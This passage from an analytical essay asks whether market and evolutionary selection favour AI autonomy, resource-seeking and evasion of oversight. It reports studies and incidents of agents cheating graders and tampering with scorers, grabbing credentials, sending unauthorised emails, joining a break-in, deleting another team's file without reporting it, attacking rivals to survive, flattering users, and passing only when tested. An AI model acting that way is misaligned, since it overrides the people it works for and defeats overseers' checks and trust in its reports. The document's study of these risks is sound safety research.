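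The agents had charged more than the competitive price even with no guidance, so rewriting the guidance made collusion steadier but didn't create it. The set-up also made coordination easy, because both sellers followed the same advice, and the model that wrote it aimed to maximise their combined profit, as a cartel would. Real rivals would normally have separate advisers, each trying to take business from the other.

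No seller went out of business in this experiment, and nobody copied the more successful of the two. In Vega-Redondo's model, copying the more successful rival drives prices down to cost, so selection between the two sellers might have undone the collusion that their shared guidance supported. If many pairs of sellers had competed and their survival had depended on their pair's average profit, as in Dixon's model, selection might have strengthened the collusion.

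### Selecting models by their test scores

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens when developers keep the models that score best on alignment tests. Each model in the simulation is a collection of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its true value, meaning the good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies.

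A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. If both numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero and have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

That is a quarter if the test is uninformative ($\rho = 0$), about a tenth if $\rho = 0.8$, and zero if the test is perfect.

With an uninformative test, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25 to about 35 per cent. The average true value of the beliefs stayed close to zero, which suggests that about half were still harmful. If so, the share of harmful beliefs that raised the score grew from 50 to roughly 69 per cent. As in the earlier example of safety tests, selection made harmful beliefs harder to detect but not more common.

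Another of the paper's figures, a seemingly more alarming rise from 0.1 to 0.318, compares two different measures. The 0.1 is the initial size of one cluster of mostly deceptive beliefs, and the 0.318 is the final share of deceptive beliefs across all clusters.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Evaluators who gradually got better at recognising harm reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and even lowered the models' true value. Combining both with a steady supply of new beliefs worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value with no significant loss of test score. These results depend on a very simple picture of a model, in which beliefs act independently and their effects add up.

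### The same rule can lead to opposite traits

An early experiment with language models gives a reason to doubt that anyone can predict traits from rewards alone. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a giving game. In each round, one member of a pair decided how much of its wealth to give up, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see how its partner had recently treated another agent. The richer half survived each game, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

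If everyone gives, everyone gets richer, so average wealth measures cooperation. Under the same selection rules, average wealth rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then fell sharply.

Even runs with the same model diverged. Cooperation grew in the Claude runs where the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its wealth, but not in the two where it gave away 44 and 47 per cent. A generous strategy succeeds only if enough others are generous too, so a small difference at the start could determine which trait spread.

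Developers have long since replaced all three models, so their ranking has no bearing on current systems. The experiment also mixed selection with planning, because the agents knew the rules and that the best half would survive. It had no neutral condition either. New Claude agents may simply have tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they read, and new GPT-4o agents less generous ones.

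*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection on selfishness more directly. Its agents ran on GPT-5-mini and lived in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they could hunt together, share food, rob and fight. Each run began with two agents of each of four types, and children inherited their parents' type exactly. The researchers counted the runs in which each type had living members at the end.

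| Whom the agent cares about | Runs survived, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 |
| Those who care about others in return | 10 |
| Its relatives | 8 |
| Itself | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst. Others avoided hunting with them, and when food was scarce they sometimes killed one another. In the four runs where agents couldn't see one another's types, the selfish agents' aggression revealed their type, and they died out every time.

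This is evidence against any claim that competition must favour agents that are selfish in the everyday sense. It is weaker evidence about which agents will do well in a modern economy, because hunting large animals rewards teamwork by design, and with only two founders of each type, luck could easily eliminate a good type.

The form of competition also matters. According to *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 per cent of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive, even under moderate pressure. When all the agents survived and competed for mates instead, they did not attack at all.

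### Traits that were there before the competition

Agents in such experiments may be aggressive without having been selected for it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents side by side with very little energy and no food. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while five other models never did. These agents were not descended from agents that had survived by attacking. The researchers attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

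The result was also fragile. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent when the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. With so few trials, a few different choices would have changed the results a lot.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal area. Four of the eight models obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. The models therefore differed widely in whether they put survival ahead of their task, even before any competition began.

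In Alchian's terms, training had already determined the supply of variants. A researcher who first looked at such agents after several rounds of competition could wrongly conclude that competition had produced a trait they had all along. The same mistake is possible in Ying's experiment, where the rate of deception was already high before revision.

### Programs that only copy themselves

All these experiments gave the agents a task or a character. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which small programs only copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote one ancestor program of 80 instructions, and random errors produced variants of it.

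Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They were too short to contain copying code, so they ran their neighbours'. Ray had not designed these parasites. Hosts that resisted them evolved next, followed by programs that captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves. An observer who knew that Tierra rewarded fast copying could have predicted shorter programs, but to predict parasites they would have had to consider how programs could use each other's code, since a parasite does well only where there are hosts.

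In a later system called Avida, programs earn extra processing time by performing logical operations. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues reported in 2003 that the most difficult operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when it alone was rewarded. An observer who knew that Avida rewarded this operation would have been right to expect it only if the steps towards it were also rewarded, which is the same problem that Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper faced.

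*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes digital organisms that evolved a way to get past a test meant to remove them.

### Which of the predicted traits have appeared?

Autonomy has the strongest theoretical case of the three traits, but none of these experiments tested it, because no agent could ask a person for approval. Pilgrim's market could be adapted to test it. Suppose an agent could pay 50 units to have a person check its answer, and the check caught every error before the 500-unit fine. At the start, when agents got 63 per cent of answers wrong, a check would save an average of 315 units in fines, so agents that used it should spread. Once only 6 per cent of answers were wrong, a check would save 30 units, less than the fee, so agents that skipped it should replace them. That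 result would support the prediction that competition removes human checks as agents improve.

The experiments provide little evidence of resource-seeking. No experiment found that selection among language-model agents led them to take more than their task required. The token market selected for agents that used less, because it charged each agent for what it used. That fits the earlier argument that selection favours excess only where the burden falls on someone else or nobody measures it. Tierra's programs did evolve to capture processing time from others, but they had no owner who could object and no task that set how much they needed.

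There is more evidence for traits related to evading oversight. El and Zou's models and Ying's agents misled buyers and voters who couldn't check what they were told. But those audiences weren't supervising an AI system, and the changes came from training and self-revision. The evidence on selection among whole systems comes from Eicher's simulation and from digital organisms far simpler than any language model. The experiments support a narrower prediction, that competition favours misleading whoever decides the winner when that judge can't see the truth and misleading them has no downside.

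We can't learn from these experiments how strong such selection is in practice, because the researchers set its strength. In the token market, for example, about a tenth of the agents went bankrupt each round under the prices the researchers chose.

The simulated selectors also never learned from experience. The token market kept paying 100 units for answers that were wrong nine times in ten, and Ying's client never discovered that a winning bidder couldn't do the job. Real customers complain, demand refunds and warn one another, and developers change their products in response. An experiment that let customers switch suppliers after finding a mistake could measure how many customers need to check their purchases before accuracy becomes profitable.

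## What has competition favoured among deployed AI systems so far?

Real customers, unlike the simulated ones, can switch suppliers when they find a mistake, so the record of 2025 and 2026 is a better test of the predictions about autonomy, resource-seeking and evading oversight. Competition favoured a trait only if customers or developers kept or expanded the systems that had more of it. Finding the trait in many systems isn't enough to show this, because training could have put it there.

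### Longer runs and fewer approvals

The best measurements of autonomy come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each of the agent's actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

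Anthropic also timed each turn, from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest turns got longer. In autumn 2025 one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. This increase was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

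Since people had to change a setting to get more autonomy, these figures are good evidence that many customers want it. They are weaker evidence that competition spreads it, because Anthropic studied one product and didn't compare the sales of more and less autonomous agents. It is also possible that no individual user became more trusting. Suppose a fifth of new users always approve automatically, the rest never do, and nobody changes. If the first group are 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 40 per cent of those who do. Alchian would have called this adoption, and Anthropic's own explanation, that users gradually come to trust the agent, adaptation. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to tell which explanation is right.

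Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they still oversaw the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That counts against Hendrycks's account, in which people stop checking. But an average interruption rate doesn't measure how many turns nobody watched.

Anthropic reports elsewhere that users accept 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. If each request takes up ten cents' worth of a user's time and every refusal prevents a mistake, the requests are still worth keeping if the average mistake costs more than $1.43. But people who click "yes" all day stop reading the requests, and then they accept the mistakes too.

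Anthropic responded to the problem of constant approval requests with an "auto mode", in which software decides whether most actions are safe enough to go ahead. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant requests, but notes that it would still have missed 11 per cent of the actions it should have prevented. Auto mode complicates the prediction that competition removes checks, because a check that takes little time and effort can survive where a more demanding one would not. Pressure for speed led Anthropic to replace a human check with an automatic one.

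Anthropic's data on its other customers' agents partly fit the prediction that autonomy will spread first in routine work. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, and only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. However, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on complex ones. Complex tasks can carry little risk, as writing a compiler usually does, and approving every step takes more work when there are more steps. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see checks that customers carried out afterwards.

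### Resources given and resources taken

People have given AI systems enormous resources. Anthropic's orders for cloud computing, for example, are evidence that a company seeks resources, not that an AI system does. A model that runs on more computers because customers like it hasn't taken anything beyond what its tasks require.

Some AI systems have reportedly taken things without being asked. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic observed its model Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquiring authentication tokens (digital keys to accounts and services) during internal use. In rare cases, the model also sent emails without permission to complete a task. Using a token without permission to finish a job is overreach, whereas collecting tokens that the job didn't need would be resource-seeking in the sense relevant here.

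Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. The largest named category is overeagerness, at 43 per cent. Unauthorised access accounts for 6.6 per cent and misuse of credentials for 1.4 per cent. No category covers hoarding money or computing power, which may only mean that the researchers didn't look for it. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified them. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because it excludes sessions in which nothing went wrong.

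In early 2026, METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, looked for long-term power-seeking goals in systems at several companies. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR saw none at any of the companies, in training or in use, though it acknowledged gaps in the monitoring.

The little evidence available suggests that customers dislike excess. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 17 per cent of users' interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This is to be expected when the people choosing an agent also pay for its use. Developers have a different incentive, because an agent that writes more earns them more per task from customers who pay by usage. Customers can't tell from the bill how much a leaner agent would have cost them. If the market does favour resource-seeking, it is more likely to appear as padded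 output than as stolen keys.

### Working around restrictions

AI agents evaded human controls in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal effects on the outside world. A more serious case involved OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of these agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

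Market selection is a poor explanation for this behaviour. The incidents happened in tests and internal work, where no customer was choosing between agents, and one of the models in the OpenAI case was an internal one. Training is a better explanation, and several pieces of evidence point to it:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, concluded that training techniques "substantially" shape how much a model cheats, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*.
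- *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes research in which the OpenAI model o3 increasingly tracked what its grader would reward as a training run went on.
- Anthropic traced unauthorised break-ins by its own models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a later analysis, Anthropic found no single root cause, but reported that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models. It suspects that changes to training were responsible.

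A defender of the selection argument could reply that competition acts through training. Customers choose capable models, so developers train hard on tasks that software can grade, and models learn to exploit the grader. Cheating would then be a correlated trait, like the inaccuracy that accompanied terseness in Pilgrim's token market. This plausibly explains where the cheating came from, but developers seem able to weaken the link between capability and cheating, since some of the most capable models now cheat least.

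Behaviour can also spread between agents without a market or further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents on six models. Each agent could see a record of its teammates' submissions. The share of agents that cheated to pass an automatic check was 33 per cent when the record was empty and 94 per cent when it contained a cheat that had passed. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

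The cheating also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These results fit poorly with selection arguments, which assume that behaviour becomes rarer when the selector rejects it. Vaid's agents inherited rejected behaviour because it stayed in the record. Someone who knew only what the reviewers accepted would have underestimated how far cheating would spread.

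### Does the market punish cheating?

If customers abandon systems that cheat, competition should make AI more honest without help from regulators. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the ranking.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
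|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The margins of error are wide, and Opus 5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

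OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates, and they were also the two largest independent AI developers by revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The dates rule out the simplest explanation for this overlap, that customers were rewarding the honesty shown in these results. The quarter had ended before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and Gray Swan published its ranking in December.

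The models customers could choose earlier in the year looked worse. Forkast reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. Gray Swan's later ranking of newer models puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The tests differ, so the reversal may not be real, but customers had no stable ranking to act on.

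A correlation between honesty and revenue could also have other causes. Richer developers can afford more safety training. Business customers may demand reliability in general, which includes honesty. The 20 models come from a few developers, so a single company's success or failure could produce the whole correlation.

Comparing companies can be misleading because models from the same company can behave very differently. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. Flash belongs to Google's cheaper and faster line, so a customer may prefer it for reasons unrelated to cheating.

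Retraining can change these rates faster than customers can by switching models. Opus 5.5 cheated 10 percentage points less than Opus 5. If both models had stayed on sale unchanged, each with half of the users, nine-tenths of users would have to be on Opus 5.5 for the average to fall from 9.1 to 5.1 per cent. Its odds against Opus 5 would have to rise ninefold. When Anthropic was outgrowing OpenAI fastest in 2026, its odds against OpenAI only doubled in a quarter. At that rate, the shift would take more than nine months and lower the average by 4 points, compared with 10 points for the one new release.

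A more direct test came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies' revenue still grew by almost half between the second quarter and the third. It might have grown faster without the incidents, but any loss of customers was too small to see.

Customers had little reason to switch from one company to the other. Switching would not have avoided the problem, the agents had misbehaved in tests and not in customers' own work, and the victims were outsiders. The agent that deleted another team's file also freed up space, as its user wanted. A market punishes misconduct when the buyer suffers from it and can find out who caused it. Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out. When UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit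 to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half of the time.

The visible response came from the developers. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. Developers have also withheld models that failed their tests. They may have acted partly because they feared losing customers or being sued, so the market could have influenced them in ways that sales don't reflect.

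Gray Swan's ranking now makes a better study possible. Researchers could compare the use of Gemini 3.8 Flash after December 2026 with that of a model that has a similar price and performance but cheats less. If use of the two models had been growing at the same rate before then and diverged afterwards, the published scores would be a plausible cause.

### A flattering model that users wanted back

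Users' preferences directly shaped a trait of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company updated the model, which then ran ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people and praise bad ideas. OpenAI explained the next month that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

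OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after people publicly mocked it. So users favoured flattery when they rated single answers but objected to it when they judged the product as a whole. Predicting whether the model would flatter users would have required knowing which of these judgements OpenAI would act on, and OpenAI switched from the first to the second within a week.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a campaign under the slogan "keep4o". The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the demand, because people on the free service couldn't choose it. Even so, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people.

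Hendrycks had predicted AI systems so charming that their users would protest at losing them. Users did protest at losing GPT-4o, which kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months before OpenAI retired it. OpenAI also responded to the complaints by making GPT-5 warmer, so the new model had part of what users missed. In the long run, this change may matter more than the extra months because it affected everyone who used GPT-5. It remains unclear whether the campaigners wanted flattery itself or other qualities, such as GPT-4o's writing style.

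### Cheap models that companies can modify

Price has had a much clearer effect on adoption than honesty or warmth. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customisable and competitive with leading American systems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives details from the report. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, and the food delivery company DoorDash has made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models.

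Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model once and run it millions of times, or try it and give up. Companies' explanations of their choices are better evidence of what buyers were selecting for. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, advertised its Composer 2 model as comparable to the top American models at a fraction of the cost. It had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

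Composer 2 also shows how traits can spread without anyone choosing them. A company that fine-tunes a cheap model inherits whatever else is in the weights, and its customers may not know where the model came from. The House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A buyer comparing prices and test scores would not notice this. The open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated far more than the best closed ones, but the open-weight group includes models from the American company Nvidia, so Chinese origin alone can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning could reduce or increase the cheating.

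*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, as saying that companies will always ignore security and safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". DoorDash's experience gives some support to his worry about dependence and to Hendrycks's point that systems become hard to remove. The company told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

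The low prices may not last. The House report says that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Buyers have therefore been selecting partly for government funding, much as buyers of American models select partly for investors' willingness to cover developers' losses. If that support ends, buyers who still want low prices could choose different models.

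## Can developers keep out traits that competition would reward?

Buyers can choose only among the models that developers offer. If a developer dislikes a model's trait, it can retrain the model or refuse to release it, even if customers would pay for the trait. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this power. In *The Selfish Machine*, they compare AI developers to animal breeders, who have used selection to produce obedient dogs.

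### Selection with a breeder

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that we can infer little about the result from this, because a process can be more or less Darwinian. They take this idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Animals with reliable inheritance and many small variations are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

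AI development also differs from clear cases of natural selection. Developers borrow from rivals, so one system can descend from several others, and they make large planned changes between versions. Boudry and Friederich think foresight is the most important difference. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and people decide which results to keep. Even if every variation were random, people could select for a trait that would never spread in the wild.

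Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Hendrycks wrote in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether the conditions hold. But they argue that Hendrycks's evidence for selfishness comes from blind selection, so he can't extend it to selection by people.

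Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI models largely meet this definition because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. *Domestication* here means that people set the selection criteria and decide what gets copied, whereas under *uncontrolled selection*, systems copy themselves and nobody sets the criteria.

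A domesticated AI system could still be dangerous. Breeders produced fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for killing would also be domesticating them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that tamed AI might serve only "whoever owns the machine".

Hendrycks's main claim was that competition takes the choice of traits away from developers. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety and avoid airlines with bad records. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected commercial pressure to erode its standards.

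Boudry and Friederich say these examples apply only where customers, regulators and liability laws favour safety. An airline's customers are on board when its plane crashes, but the victims of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents were outsiders. Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well.

Domestication might fail if a system that already wanted to survive worked out what developers were selecting for and hid whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument threatens to be circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks selection alone creates selfishness, but training could make a model selfish and selection could then preserve the trait. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule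 out disasters from deception that began in some other way.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about uncontrolled selection. They would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations.

### Many breeders instead of one

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The abstract, available in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios (domestication) from "ecosystem" scenarios (uncontrolled selection). Boudry published a commentary in July, and the three researchers replied.

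In their April paper, they objected that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model or an agent template, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect what spreads. In the longer version of the commentary, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that dogs and crops also came from thousands of breeders with no common plan. He argues that having many different selectors should make AI systems less likely to all become selfish, just as dog breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog.

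This is right for traits on which selectors disagree, but people who want AI for different purposes may share some preferences. Nearly every company that deploys an agent wants it to be faster and cheaper, so any trait that comes with speed and low cost can spread across all their systems.

Variety is also less reassuring if a single dangerous system could do great harm. Having many developers makes it less likely that every system becomes dangerous but more likely that at least one does. If 100 developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous system, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

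The April paper also pointed out that selection continues after a model's release. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to the people doing the selecting. Tobacco companies made cigarettes addictive for profit, and he thinks calling the cigarettes selfish would explain nothing.

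He has a good point about blame, but whether a harmful system came from blind selection or from somebody's business plan makes little difference to predicting traits. The developer's preference for docility will predict the traits of the systems people end up using only if later selectors share that preference or can't undo the docility.

### Selecting for intelligence

A farmer who breeds cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. Müller and his co-authors think AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, and people control animals through their superior cognitive ability. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns in its statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that this selection will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control.

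Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have spent decades selecting them for strength, and they now far surpass the best human players without having become any harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance must come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can be very capable in one area without tending to resist control. They are weaker evidence about agents that write code and operate computers, since the skills that make these agents useful could also help them get around restrictions. But some very capable models have low cheating rates, which suggests that even in these agents the ability to escape and the tendency to try are separate traits.

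An equation from quantitative genetics locates the disagreement. Let $\beta_C$ be the strength of selection on capability and $\beta_D$ the strength of selection on docility, each measured with the other trait held fixed. The change in average docility over one generation is then

$$\Delta \bar z_D = G_{DD}\,\beta_D + G_{CD}\,\beta_C.$$

Here $G_{DD}$ measures how much variants differ in docility in ways their successors inherit. $G_{CD}$ measures how inherited differences in capability and docility vary together. In Boudry's chess example, $G_{CD}$ is zero, so selecting for strength does not change docility. Müller and his co-authors expect it to be negative for AI systems in general. If $G_{DD}$ is 1 and $G_{CD}$ is −0.3, docility falls unless developers select for it at least 0.3 times as strongly as they select for capability.

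The equation describes only selection, but retraining could also add or remove docility. A developer could estimate $G_{CD}$ by training many variants and checking whether the more capable ones and their successors were less docile. Such links between traits can be strong. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, selection for brevity sharply reduced accuracy.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) refers to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. The trade-off is easiest to see for autonomy. An agent that waits for approval less often can finish more work without its user, but it also gives its user fewer chances to stop it. Developers can reduce the trade-off with automatic checks, but they can't remove it just by training the agent to be well-meaning.

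### Judging systems by what they do

Müller and colleagues also argue that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Developers will judge systems by their outward behaviour, because they can't tell from the weights how a system will behave in untested situations. Developers may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry calls this "probably true, and not without risk", but replies that breeders always worked this way until recently. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, and *The Selfish Machine* mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

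A developer can copy a faulty model millions of times within days, whereas a breeder's mistake starts with one litter or crop. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a serious failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its rate of serious failure could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it could fail seriously up to 3,000 times a day. The developer would need about 30 million tests without a serious failure to be equally confident that the model would average no more than one a day.

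Even this assumes the tests resemble ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests. If deceiving evaluators also brings a system more resources, selection can favour deception, as Harris showed for programs that design their successors.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when tests are inconclusive. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He allows that a narrower principle might apply to catastrophes, but doubts that the experts who predict one understand what it means for a system to have goals.

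### Does imperfect removal breed resistance?

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of evolving AI will select most strongly for traits that help it escape control. Antibiotics similarly kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

Boudry agrees about systems that have already gone feral. He expects some to do so eventually, by accident or through malice, and thinks they would be hard to eradicate because every attempt would favour the hardiest. But he predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He expects docile AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. (One of his readers added that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors, so escaped AI systems might start out fairly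 docile too.)

For systems still under human control, whether the comparison with antibiotics holds depends on where replacements come from. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 systems misbehave openly and one misbehaves only when unwatched. Each inspection removes 90 per cent of those that misbehave openly and never catches the hidden kind. The developer then brings the total back to 1,000, either by copying the survivors at random or by copying a well-behaved version from its archive.

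| Inspections so far | Hidden offenders if replacements copy the survivors | Hidden offenders if replacements copy the well-behaved version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 91 | 1 |
| 3 | 500 | 1 |

Bacteria correspond to the middle column because the survivors refill the space left by the dead. A developer who controls copying can stay in the right-hand column even with imperfect inspections. But this requires an archived version without the hidden trait, and a developer who judges only by behaviour can't be certain of having one. If the archived version has the trait, every replacement will spread it.

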